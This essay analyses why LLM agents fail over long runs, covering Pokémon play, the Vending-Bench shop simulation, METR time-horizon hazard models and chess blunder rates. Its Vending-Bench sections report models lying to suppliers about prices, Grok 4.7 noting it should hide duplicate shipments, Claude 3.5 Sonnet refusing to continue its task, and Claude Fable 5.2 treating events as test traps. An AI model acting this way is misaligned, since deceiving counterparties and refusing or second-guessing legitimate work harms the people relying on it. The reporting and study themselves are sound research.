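Gemini 2.5 Pro spent many hours in Pokémon Blue repeatedly looking for tea, an item that does not exist in that game. A thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, the guard wants tea instead. The model's training data evidently included information about the remakes. Searching could not easily correct the mistake, because a well-hidden item would also be hard to find.

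Such errors lasted because they entered the model's summaries and list of goals, a problem that *Gemini 2.5* calls "context poisoning". Once a summary replaces the original messages, the context contains the false statement without the evidence that led to it. Several parts of the context may repeat the statement, so it looks well supported even though every copy comes from one mistake. In one case, the model planned to walk in and out of a house to try to make a guard move.

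Summaries can also lose true information. If Gemini took 68,000 turns, its harness compressed the older summaries 68 times. Even if each compression had a 99% chance of keeping a particular fact, a fact from the start would have only about a 50% chance of surviving all 68 (0.99⁶⁸ ≈ 0.50).

For the second run, Zhang told Gemini to play as if it were new to the game and to disregard what it knew about events and item locations. This prevented several of the earlier errors, but it may also have kept Gemini from using helpful knowledge at critical points. Claude's prompt included a similar reminder not to trust its own knowledge, according to *Claude Plays Pokemon*.

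The copy of Gemini that reviewed play every 25 turns was meant to catch false beliefs, but it sometimes strengthened them. It read the same context as the player and had the same training, so it was likely to make the same mistakes. Majority voting in chess has this weakness too. The reviewer also suggested next steps from its memory of the game, and Zhang warns that these suggestions were often wrong.

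Helpers with a narrower task did better. Gemini often got stuck in mazes where the exit looked close but the only route to it was long. When the pathfinding copy received the whole maze as a single problem, it could solve some of these mazes on the first attempt if the prompt was not too long.

Long contexts also seemed to cause loops. Gemini can accept over a million tokens, but as its context grew well beyond 100,000, it tended to repeat earlier actions instead of making new plans. *Gemini 2.5* describes this observation as anecdotal.

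The same report describes a decline in the model's reasoning when its team was in danger. At these times the model wrote repeatedly about healing or escaping, and sometimes it stopped using the pathfinding helper altogether. The report calls this simulated "panic", and viewers learned to recognise it. But nobody measured how much worse the model played. Teams tend to run low on health deep inside caves, where finding the way is also hardest, so the location could account for some of the decline.

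### A vending machine and $500

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether models could run a simple business for months of simulated time. The agent starts with $500 and a vending machine with twelve slots, and pays a $2 daily fee. It searches the internet for wholesalers and orders stock by email, and GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies. A second agent does the physical work, such as filling the machine, collecting cash and setting prices. Each action takes five minutes to five hours of simulated time, and the main agent can also skip to the next morning.

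The simulation gives each product a reference price, a normal level of sales, and a price elasticity, which determines how strongly sales respond to price. With an elasticity of −2, for instance, charging 10% more than the reference price would cut sales by about 20%. The simulation then adjusts sales for the weekday, season, weather and range of products, and adds random variation.

A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten consecutive days. The prompt contains only the last 30,000 tokens of the record. For anything older, the agent has a scratchpad and two databases that it can write to and search. Its score is its final net worth, which is its cash plus its unsold stock at the price it paid.

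Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. For comparison, one person with no prior knowledge of the task played for five hours through a similar interface.

| Player | Mean net worth | Worst run | Fewest items sold in a run | Average day sales stopped | Average day memory filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 0 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 0 | 86 | 52 |
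| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 | 67 (end of run) | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 0 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 65 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 0 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 0 | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 0 | 50 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 108 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 118 | 25 | 111 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had by far the highest average, but it made a profit in only three of its five runs, compared with four of five for o3-mini. In its best run, Sonnet tracked the stock and average sales of each product and noticed that it sold more at weekends, a pattern the human player missed.

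A model's lowest net worth across runs is a poor measure of reliability in the simulated shop, because an agent that gives up immediately loses only $2 a day. Sonnet sold nothing in its worst run but finished with $476, far more than GPT-4o had after its worst run, even though GPT-4o sold at least 108 items in every run. The number of items sold shows these failures more clearly.

The human result is also limited, since a single run cannot show how much a person's results vary. Backlund and Petersson expect human results to vary much less than the models' did, partly because their player thought bankruptcy very unlikely. Their expectation is reasonable for such a simple task but untested.

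### From a late delivery to an abandoned business

Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, began to fail over a delivery time. The collapse developed in six steps:

1. A supplier's email gave an expected arrival date. On the morning of that date, the model treated the goods as delivered, although they could arrive later in the day.
2. The model told its helper to fill the machine. The helper reported an error because the goods were not in storage.
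3. The model had also misread the rules. It thought the business would fail after ten days without sales, when the actual limit was ten days without paying the fee. A short delay therefore looked like an approaching disaster.
4. By message 190, the model was searching for emergency contacts. It then wrote to an "Executive Team" about a system failure, and at message 245 it announced that the business was closing.
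5. The simulation went on charging $2 a day. The model reported these charges as unauthorised, and at message 359 it addressed a complaint about "cyber financial crime" to the FBI.
6. At message 391, the model refused to continue. It answered further prompts with increasingly strange notices, including one about the laws of physics, until its last reply, message 1,076, was empty.

Every step made some sense given the ones before it. The daily fee was evidence that the business was still open, but the model had already concluded that it was closed, so it interpreted the fee as theft. The model could have recovered for a long time, since it still had about $476 and only needed to wait for the email confirming delivery or check the storage again later.

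The harness did little to help. Whenever the model stopped using its tools, the harness sent the message "Continue on your mission by using your tools," which contained no new information about the goods. Similarly, another attempt at a chess move did not help Kimi K2 when it had misread the board.

Other models also wrongly assumed that their goods had arrived, and then failed in different ways. o3-mini began writing the names of its tools in ordinary text instead of calling them, and did nothing useful for about 1,300 messages. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting money. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, too early, and accused the supplier of keeping its payment. It then sent daily legal threats whose deadlines shrank from 30 days to one second.

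Many of the collapses began with the same misunderstanding, and a clearer delivery email might have prevented them. They are therefore weaker evidence of a general decline over time than they appear. The experiment does show that these models were bad at reconsidering a mistaken belief once they had begun to act on it.

### Whether a full memory caused the collapses

Backlund and Petersson also checked whether models failed because their memory was full. On average, Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its memory filled, while Haiku stopped 24 days before. Across the nine models, the correlation between the date memory filled and the date sales stopped was 0.167. They conclude that the growing prompt cannot be the only cause of the failures.

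This conclusion is sound, but the low correlation depends on one unusual model. Gemini 2.0 Pro's memory filled on day 111, long after it had stopped selling. Its mean and worst results are also identical, which suggests it was run only once. Among the other eight models, the correlation is 0.81.

Even a correlation that high would not show that a full memory causes collapse. A model that writes many messages per simulated day fills its memory early, but it also uses up its 2,000 messages in fewer days, so its sales have to stop earlier. The day its memory fills and the day its sales stop would therefore tend to be correlated even if memory had no effect.

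Backlund and Petersson tested the effect of memory size more directly by giving GPT-4o mini 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens of recent history. It did worse with more. If forgetting old messages had been the main problem, a larger memory should have helped. This evidence is only suggestive, because there were five runs per setting and the results varied widely, but it agrees with the traces, in which models misread recent emails rather than forgetting old ones.

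### A full year with newer models

Vending-Bench 2, from Backlund and Petersson's company Andon Labs, extends the simulation to a full year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may now overcharge, send something other than what they promised, deliver late or go out of business, and customers can demand refunds. Agents also have better tools for notes and reminders. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year.

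The table combines scores from Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard with newer results from its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The leaderboard averages five runs per model, while the three newest models in the second source were run six times each.

| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 ± $1,074 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 ± $2,094 |
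| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 ± $1,181 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 ± $1,338 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 |

The leading models no longer seem to become less active during a run. In the original test, all the main models used their tools much less after about 120 days. Andon Labs reports that the best models now work at a steady rate throughout the year and find good prices by bargaining or changing suppliers. A low score today may therefore reflect weak negotiation rather than a collapse partway through the run.

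According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000 a year, or about four times Astra's result. Unlike this estimate, the $844 in the original test was an actual person's result.

Individual runs still vary. If the margins in the table are standard deviations, Astra's runs typically differed from its average by about 7%, and Opus 5's by 19%. If they are standard errors, the figures are about 15% and 42%. Either way, the roughly $1,900 gap between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 could easily be due to chance. More runs would settle such questions, but a simulated year with Astra costs $810, so thirty runs would cost over $24,000.

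Models can also still misremember past events. Andon Labs notes that models get prices wrong "all the time", so it counts a false statement to a supplier as a lie only if the correct figure was in the model's context or the model's reasoning shows that it invented the number. By that standard, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all lied to suppliers. In one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied its real prices by about 0.79 and presented the results as a previous supplier's prices.

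Knowledge from training can mislead a model in the shop, just as knowledge of the remakes misled Gemini in Pokémon. Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th on Vending-Bench 2, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese article based on a post by Andon Labs. The model recalled the original Vending-Bench paper and suspected it was being tested. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as test questions. It was partly right, since the rules do include dishonest suppliers and sudden bankruptcies. But it bargained weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. Its suspicions may have made it overcautious, though the article does not establish that they caused the low score.

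Other researchers have since built their own simulated businesses. *AutoVend* (2026) lists a supermarket, several kinds of online shop, and a group of online stores that share a warehouse. It also points out that a final balance reveals little about why an agent succeeded or failed, so it examines how performance changes over time and with the size of the business.

Andon Labs has moved on to real businesses. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon each started five companies with $1,000 per company. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all fifteen lost money in the first 77 hours. Astra made no sales but came first because it lost the least, an average of $89 per company. As in the original Vending-Bench, an agent that did little scored better than one that tried and failed. Three days is also too short to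 test whether a model can keep a business on course.

### Recovery and the role of notes

Gemini recovered from most of its errors in Pokémon because it kept trying new actions. On a sloping road that pushes the player south, it once got trapped on a tile because the harness couldn't press buttons quickly enough to escape. After four hours of failed attempts, it got out by using a move that carries the player to another town. In another run, it lost to a gym leader, then spent more than 24 hours training two suitable creatures and won the rematch.

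The worst shop runs failed because the model stopped acting while it still had money. Recovery was still possible at that point. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure at message 245, but more than 800 messages later it noticed that a delivery email had arrived after its attempt to fill the machine. It tried again and made some sales.

The $2 daily fee does not explain why the shop runs failed more completely. When Backlund and Petersson removed it, GPT-4o mini sold no more than before and often just skipped from one day to the next.

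Gemini's harness had two kinds of memory. Software drew the map directly from the game's data, so the map stayed accurate even when the model's reasoning was wrong. The model wrote the summaries and goals itself, so they could preserve its mistakes. Claude's knowledge base held locations and button sequences, according to Futurism, and an error in either could lead to mistakes later in the game in the same way. An automatic inventory report each morning would probably have helped the shop agents more than a larger scratchpad, because it would have shown them what had actually arrived.

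A model also has to read its notes to use the information in them. In the original Vending-Bench, the human player wrote down suppliers' addresses and account numbers for later use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary of every day but never retrieved one. Backlund and Petersson suggest that writing the summaries may still have helped it reason.

A model that follows its notes can repeat bad decisions as reliably as good ones. In Vending-Bench 2, Grok 4.7 sometimes received duplicate shipments by mistake, and it wrote in its notes that it should hide them from the supplier.

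## How errors accumulate over a long run

Many of the failures in the games came late. o3 lost its queen two moves after its opening knowledge ran out, LoGos lost a lead it had held for 160 moves, and some shop agents stopped selling after months of simulated trade. A player with the same small chance of failing at every step would also fail eventually, so a late failure does not prove that a model got worse as it went on. It therefore helps to work out first what pattern of failures a constant chance would produce.

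### A constant hazard and its half-life

Suppose the hazard rate is a constant λ. The chance of getting through a run of length *t* without failing is then

*S*(*t*) = *e*^(−λ*t*).

This is the continuous form of *q*ⁿ, with λ = −ln *q* per step. Survival halves every (ln 2)/λ, as it does in radioactive decay, and the length that a player completes with probability *p* is *T*ₚ = −(ln *p*)/λ. Dividing the length completed 80% of the time by the length completed half the time gives

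*T*₈₀/*T*₅₀ = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.2231/0.6931 ≈ 0.32.

The rate λ cancels, so weak and strong players should have the same ratio if their hazards are constant.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that AI agents fail roughly in this way. The data came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, mostly on software tasks. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, runs agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve to their success rates. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human expert time, at which the curve crosses 50%. Agents usually finish the tasks much faster than a person would.

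In Ord's explanation, longer tasks contain more subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. Doubling the length then squares the chance of success, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. Under these assumptions, an agent succeeds 90% of the time only on tasks about a seventh as long as its half-life, and 99% of the time only on tasks about a seventieth as long.

### Checking the ratio against METR's horizons

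METR's horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from Ord, and those for o3 and GPT-5 come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts. The last column is explained below.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Matching Weibull *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | – | – | 0.32 | 1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| o3 | 92 min | 20 min | 0.22 | 0.74 |
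| GPT-5 | 137 min | 25 min | 0.18 | 0.67 |

All three ratios are below 0.32, so success falls off more gradually with length than a constant hazard predicts. The Weibull curve, *S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*s*)ᵏ), allows for this. Its hazard is constant when *k* = 1, falls over time when *k* is smaller and rises when *k* is larger. In January 2026, a new analysis of METR's data found *k* below 1 for every model. The next month, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis. Ord puts *k* at about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for humans.

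METR reads both horizons off one fitted curve, so their ratio depends only on the curve's slope. The ratios are therefore uncertain, because different fits give different slopes. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, fitted the same kind of curve to METR's older data and got a slope for GPT-5 that implies a ratio of 0.29. METR corrected a mistake in its fitting in March 2026, which may explain part of the difference from METR's ratio.

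A small change in the success rate also moves the 80% horizons a long way, because all three lie between 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks in this range are almost equally difficult for AI agents. Errors in the human times matter less for this purpose. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, estimates that a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the ratio would stay the same if the error stretched all the times equally.

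Newer models seem to depart from 0.32 in the same direction. In Zhao's fits to METR's larger, more recent set of tasks, nine of the ten models with 50% horizons above 100 minutes have ratios of 0.25 or less. The horizons of the strongest models are themselves uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. METR added much longer tasks in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

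The choice of curve matters most when estimating horizons at high reliability. GPT-5's 50% horizon is 137 minutes. Its 99% horizon would be about two minutes under a constant hazard, but about seven seconds under a Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6. Ord reasonably concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

### Why a flatter curve does not show a falling hazard

A ratio below 0.32 can arise even if the hazard on every task is constant. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half the tasks and eight hours on the rest. It succeeds on 71% of one-hour tasks, the average of 50% and 91.7%. A single constant hazard would predict 6% on eight-hour tasks (0.71⁸). The agent manages 25%, even though it never becomes more reliable during a task, because nearly all its successes at that length are on the easier tasks. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao proves that any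 of METR's fitted curves with a ratio of 0.25 or less could be such a mixture.

Zhao gets further by using repeated runs. Suppose the chance of completing a task of length *t* is exp(−*Z*(*t*/*s*)ᵏ), where *Z* is the task's own difficulty. The chance that two independent runs both succeed is the square of this, exp(−2*Z*(*t*/*s*)ᵏ), which equals the chance of completing one equally difficult task 2^(1/*k*) times as long. If the hazard is constant (*k* = 1), an agent should succeed twice in a row half the time on tasks half as long as its ordinary 50% horizon. For the ten models above, the median is closer to 70% of that horizon, which corresponds to a rising hazard.

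This is fairly fragile evidence against a falling hazard. The 95% interval excludes a constant hazard for nine of the ten models in the main analysis, but for none of them when Zhao keeps only tasks that METR timed with real human attempts. The method also assumes that a long task behaves like a short one continued for longer. If long tasks are instead harder for agents in ways that human time doesn't measure, Zhao would get the same numbers even if agents didn't deteriorate during a run.

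### Forty moves without a blunder

In chess experiments by Kolasani and colleagues, o4-mini at medium reasoning effort blundered on 4.2% of its moves against a random player. If every move carried that hazard independently, the model's chance of avoiding a blunder would be about 80% over five of its own moves, 50% over 16 (the half-life) and 18% over 40 (0.958⁴⁰).

Small changes in the blunder rate have large effects over a long game. At low effort, o4-mini blundered on 11.2% of moves, which gives it less than a 1% chance of playing 40 moves without a blunder. Adding the list of past moves to the prompt cut the rate to 1.6%, which raises that chance to 52%.

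These figures are the chances of playing without a blunder, and a player can blunder and still win, especially against an opponent that moves at random. They also depend heavily on the assumption that blunders are independent of one another. Suppose o4-mini's blunders always came in groups of three, with the same overall rate of 4.2%. A group would then begin on only 1.4% of moves, and about 57% of forty-move stretches would have no blunders. A user therefore can't work out how many games will go wrong from an average blunder rate alone.

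### When earlier mistakes stay in the text

The clearest case of a rising hazard is the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns values between −99 and 99 to many five-letter words. On each turn the model receives one word, looks up its value and adds it to the total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time.

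The best model in the main test was Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, and its chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn on whether the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. An early mistake therefore did not automatically make later turns count as wrong, but accuracy still declined from turn to turn.

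Either the growing length of the text or the mistakes in it could have caused the decline. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues varied the share of planted errors in the record, starting from none. If accuracy drops between the first turn and the hundredth with an error-free record, the cause must be length. Any further drop as they add errors must come from the errors, and they call this second effect self-conditioning.

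Both effects appeared, but model size helped with only one. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, all with over 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record of earlier turns was correct, but they got worse as the share of errors in it increased. This may be because models learn to continue text in the most likely way, and a record full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

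The accuracy of the reasoning versions of Qwen3 held steady even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible causes. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to work toward the right answer instead of continuing the pattern. Or earlier turns may influence them less, since the harness removes their earlier reasoning and their new reasoning did not refer back to old answers. The second cause would be less reassuring in a game like Diplomacy, where a player has to use what happened in earlier turns.

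Other remedies worked less well. Asking models to recheck their totals each turn helped some of them early on, but this filled the context sooner and introduced new arithmetic errors. Majority voting barely helped. Keeping only the most recent turns did help, but this works because the latest total contains everything the model needs. A chess position contains nearly everything a model needs to continue, but the latest turns of a negotiation do not.

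Reasoning also let models complete longer runs in a single reply. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 values with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the chance of an error was the same at every step within a reply, GPT-5 made about one error in 9,800 steps and Gemini about one in 540.

Later researchers have run related tests. Zhao's list of controlled experiments that score errors step by step or vary the length of one task includes Hou and colleagues (2025), who use repetitive prediction tasks, and Serval (2026), who studies injected context. Evidence from more realistic work is less conclusive. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that require research), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48%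 on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). They looked for agents repeating their mistakes, which an agent with one fixed misunderstanding would also do.

The evidence from chess is mixed. Carlini's completion model played worse after an absurd game record than after a normal one that led to the same position, which is consistent with self-conditioning. But o4-mini and Grok 3 Mini blundered less when they were shown their past moves, including their blunders. Both are reasoning models, so this fits the Qwen3 result, and the benefit of knowing how the position arose may have outweighed any harm.

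### When errors can be repaired

Repair has the opposite effect on long runs. Suppose an agent goes wrong on 1% of steps. If it never recovers, it has gone wrong by step 100 in 63% of runs. If it instead notices and fixes an existing error with a 10% chance per step, the share of runs in trouble levels off at

0.01/(0.01 + 0.10) ≈ 9%.

Making the run ten times longer then barely lowers the success rate. The plot of success rate against run length drops a little and flattens out, as it would if the hazard rate fell to zero, even though the agent makes mistakes as often as before.

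Human results have this flatter shape. In METR's data, people completed about half of 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of 12-hour ones. Twelve hours is eight times as long, so a constant hazard would predict a success rate of 0.5⁸, or 0.4%. Ord mistakenly gives the prediction as 6.25%, which makes the gap look much smaller than it is. People may be better at fixing earlier mistakes. They may also differ in ability, in which case the most able would account for most of the long successes, as in the mixture in the two-task example.

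How much repair can help depends on the game. A forfeit in chess is final, and a player who loses a queen can recover only if the opponent errs or a pawn promotes. In Pokémon almost every mistake was reversible. The shop agents could also have recovered, but several never checked the false belief that had caused their mistakes. Being able to reverse mistakes therefore lowers the hazard only if the model notices that something is wrong.

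### When one misunderstanding causes many errors

Failures can also cluster, so a run contains many errors or none. In the shop, one misread delivery date led to hundreds of useless messages, and Kimi K2's retries in chess failed together because they were based on the same misreading of the board. Counting every bad message or illegal attempt as a separate failure would greatly exaggerate how often these models went wrong and understate how serious each failure was.

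METR's tasks show similar clustering across separate attempts. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run were a coin toss, six runs of a task would all have the same result only 3% of the time. Zhao cites figures from Nguyen and Fithian showing that, over the whole data set, repeated runs of a model on a task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent.

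A second attempt helps less when failures cluster on particular tasks. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, two attempts would solve 75% of the tasks. If a third of the tasks were always solved, a third were never solved and the rest had a 50% chance on each attempt, two attempts would solve only 58% (1/3 + 0.75/3).

### Length and unfamiliarity in chess

Early chess positions occur in many published games, while a position at move 30 has often never occurred before. If a model blunders more at move 30 than at move 5, the cause could be the number of moves played or the unfamiliar position. Collecting more games from the normal starting position will not separate these causes, because length and unfamiliarity nearly always increase together in such games.

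Balogh and Jelasity's random openings only partly avoid this problem, because the stranger openings were also longer and gave the model more moves to follow. Their models' failures beyond 150 moves are just as ambiguous, because no training game was that long.

Difficulty also changes during a game, and so does the set of games still in progress. Models that lose track of the board tend to forfeit early, so the games that reach move 60 are disproportionately ones that were going well. This can hide a rising hazard, as can the fact that further blunders aren't counted once a player is losing badly.

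### An experiment that would separate the causes

Chess has an advantage over METR's tasks here because a new game can start from any position. An experimenter could take positions from around move 20 of ordinary games and pair each with an unfamiliar position, reached by random moves, that a chess engine rates as equally balanced and equally hard to play. The same model would play on from both positions against the same engine.

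It would play each pair both with fresh prompts and with a running context that includes its earlier moves and reasoning. Both conditions would supply the position in FEN, so that a model could not fail merely because it had to reconstruct the board. The explanations then predict different patterns:

| Cause of the errors | Fresh-prompt play | Running-context play |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | Same steady blunder rate from both starts | The same |
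| Unfamiliar positions | More blunders from the unfamiliar start, beginning with the first move | The same |
| Growing context or earlier mistakes | No increase with length | Blunders increase with length from both starts |

Several causes may operate at once. An unfamiliar position may cause the first blunder, and the record of that blunder in the running context may cause the next. If so, the running context should do more harm after an unfamiliar start than after a familiar one.

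Another comparison would separate the effects of context length and of mistakes in the context. The experimenter would write two game records of equal length that end in the same position, one with sensible moves and one in which both sides blunder. If a model plays worse after the second record, it is reacting to the mistakes. Carlini's puzzles come close to this design, but their absurd records were strange as well as bad, so they don't isolate the effect of mistakes.

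*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a statistical model that would suit the results. It estimates the hazard *h*(*t*) at each step from

ln(*h*(*t*)/(1 − *h*(*t*))) = α*ₜ* + *X*β,

where α*ₜ* is a separate baseline for each step and *X* describes the conditions, here the starting position, the type of prompt and the difficulty of the move. A game that ends without a blunder still counts, as a clean run up to its last move. The paper models only the first event in each episode. Self-conditioning begins after the first mistake, so a chess version would have to include later moves too, with the number of earlier blunders as another condition. Playing each position several times would show whether a model's blunders cluster in particular positions.

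The experiment would be fairly large but feasible. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the blunder rate from 4% to 6%, it would need about 1,860 moves per condition, or 47 games of 40 moves, if blunders are independent. If blunders within a game have a correlation of 0.05, it would need about 137 games per condition. Detecting whether the running context raises the blunder rate by two percentage points more after an unfamiliar start than after a familiar one would take roughly twice that many games in each of the four conditions, or about 1,100 in all.

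## Whether game results predict the reliability of deployed agents

A company deciding whether to let a language model handle refunds or purchasing might look at the lost queens and the abandoned shops and conclude that the model would be unreliable at work too. The argument behind this conclusion has four steps:

1. Games test strategic reasoning.
2. General-purpose models play games inconsistently.
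3. Deployed agents use the same reasoning as models playing games.
4. Deployed agents will therefore be inconsistent.

The conclusion may be true of a particular agent even if the argument for it is weak. Each premise is partly true, and the third has the least evidence.

### What a bad game result measures

A game score reflects both a model's strategic reasoning and how well it follows the harness's instructions. In an error analysis of 76 models playing chess, Kolasani and colleagues found that 54 had games that ended abnormally. About 65% of those failures happened because a model gave too many invalid replies, most of which contained no action that the harness could recognise. A deployed agent can fail in the same way, for example by writing a badly formed command. This problem is separate from poor strategy, and developers can often fix it without changing the model. In the same experiments,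 DeepSeek R1's score nearly doubled when a second model rewrote its replies.

Many models play inconsistently, but this depends on the version and the game. The strongest models of late 2026 rarely attempt an illegal chess move, and they run a simulated shop steadily for a year. Their results vary widely between games, though. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, leads at chess but comes last at Dots and Boxes. If chess results poorly predict how a model plays another game, they probably also poorly predict how reliably it handles customer service.

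### Whether skill at games goes with other skills

Kolasani and colleagues compared the chess ratings from their engine games with scores on LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming. The linear correlation was 0.686 (*p* = 0.0888). They call this moderately strong and take it as a sign that their chess test draws on general reasoning.

The evidence is thin, because a correlation of 0.686 has that *p*-value only if the sample size is seven. With so few entries, the 95% interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.95, so the true relationship could be almost perfect or absent. The seven entries also came from at most four models, since o3-mini and o4-mini each played at three levels of reasoning effort. More effort tends to raise scores in both chess and programming, which could produce a correlation even if the two skills had little else in common.

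Both tests also measure average success, so even a perfect correlation would show only that models better at chess are also better at programming. To find out whether a model whose chess varies from game to game also varies from one attempt at a job to the next, researchers would have to measure run-to-run variance for the same models in games and in ordinary work. They would need about 29 models for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5.

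Absolute levels of skill do not carry over from games to other tasks. Kolasani and colleagues note that OpenAI's o1 solved 74% of the problems in AIME, an American mathematics competition, with one attempt at each, and reached the 89th percentile on the programming site Codeforces. The newer o3, set to low reasoning effort, played chess only slightly better than the average Chess.com member. Someone judging these models by their chess would have badly underestimated their programming ability.

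If training a model on games improves its other reasoning, that would support the idea that games and other tasks share skills. *SPIRAL* (2025) has models play against themselves in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, and argues that reinforcement learning on these games encourages reasoning. But this concerns what a model can learn from games, whereas a company choosing an agent needs to know what an existing game score predicts.

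Game training can also fail to carry over from one task to another within the same game. The Go-trained model LoGos, for example, answered an easy life-and-death puzzle with a move in a different part of the board.

### The chance of succeeding every time

Developers can avoid relying on games by running an agent repeatedly on tasks like the ones it will do. A common measure is pass^*k* (read "pass hat *k*"), the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed. Rabanser and colleagues trace its use for consistency to the 2024 paper that introduced τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

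pass^*k* = *p*ᵏ.

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time therefore has only a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43).

A similar-looking measure, pass@*k*, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, or 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. For the same agent and eight attempts, it is above 99.99999%. This measure suits a programmer who can try several solutions and keep one that works, but it is misleading for an airline, which has to change each customer's booking correctly the first time.

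Testers have to compute pass^*k* for each task and then average the results, because the overall success rate does not show whether the failures always fall on the same tasks. The two players who each won 80% of their attempts at ten chess positions are an example.

The measure also needs enough runs. If an agent succeeds *c* times in *n* runs of a task, the usual estimate is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes:

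C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. Four successes in five runs give a pass^2 of 6/10. Five runs contain no group of eight, so a tester who wants pass^8 from five runs has to assume that the attempts are independent.

### What direct tests of agents found

Rabanser and colleagues measure more than repeated success. They borrow four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and split them into twelve measures:

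| Dimension | What the measures cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar steps and cost about the same |
| Robustness | Whether the agent still succeeds after tool faults, changed data formats or reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm that does |

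The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing and work with files. The second benchmark was a set of 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, which remained after an audit found errors in 24 of the original 50. Each agent did every task five times. It also received five rewordings of the instructions and faced tool faults injected with a probability of 0.2. After finishing a task, it rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

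Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the results, lists average accuracies from 16.7% to 80.0%. Overall reliability, an average of the first three dimensions, ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in ability brought only small gains in reliability.

That conclusion depends partly on how the overall score is constructed. Robustness counts for a third of it, and every agent scores at least 0.84 on robustness, which leaves little room for improvement. The six most accurate agents are also the six most reliable. The least reliable agent falls 0.31 short of a perfect score and the most reliable falls 0.13 short, a considerable difference. The results are better evidence that good agents are still unreliable in some ways than that reliability has not improved.

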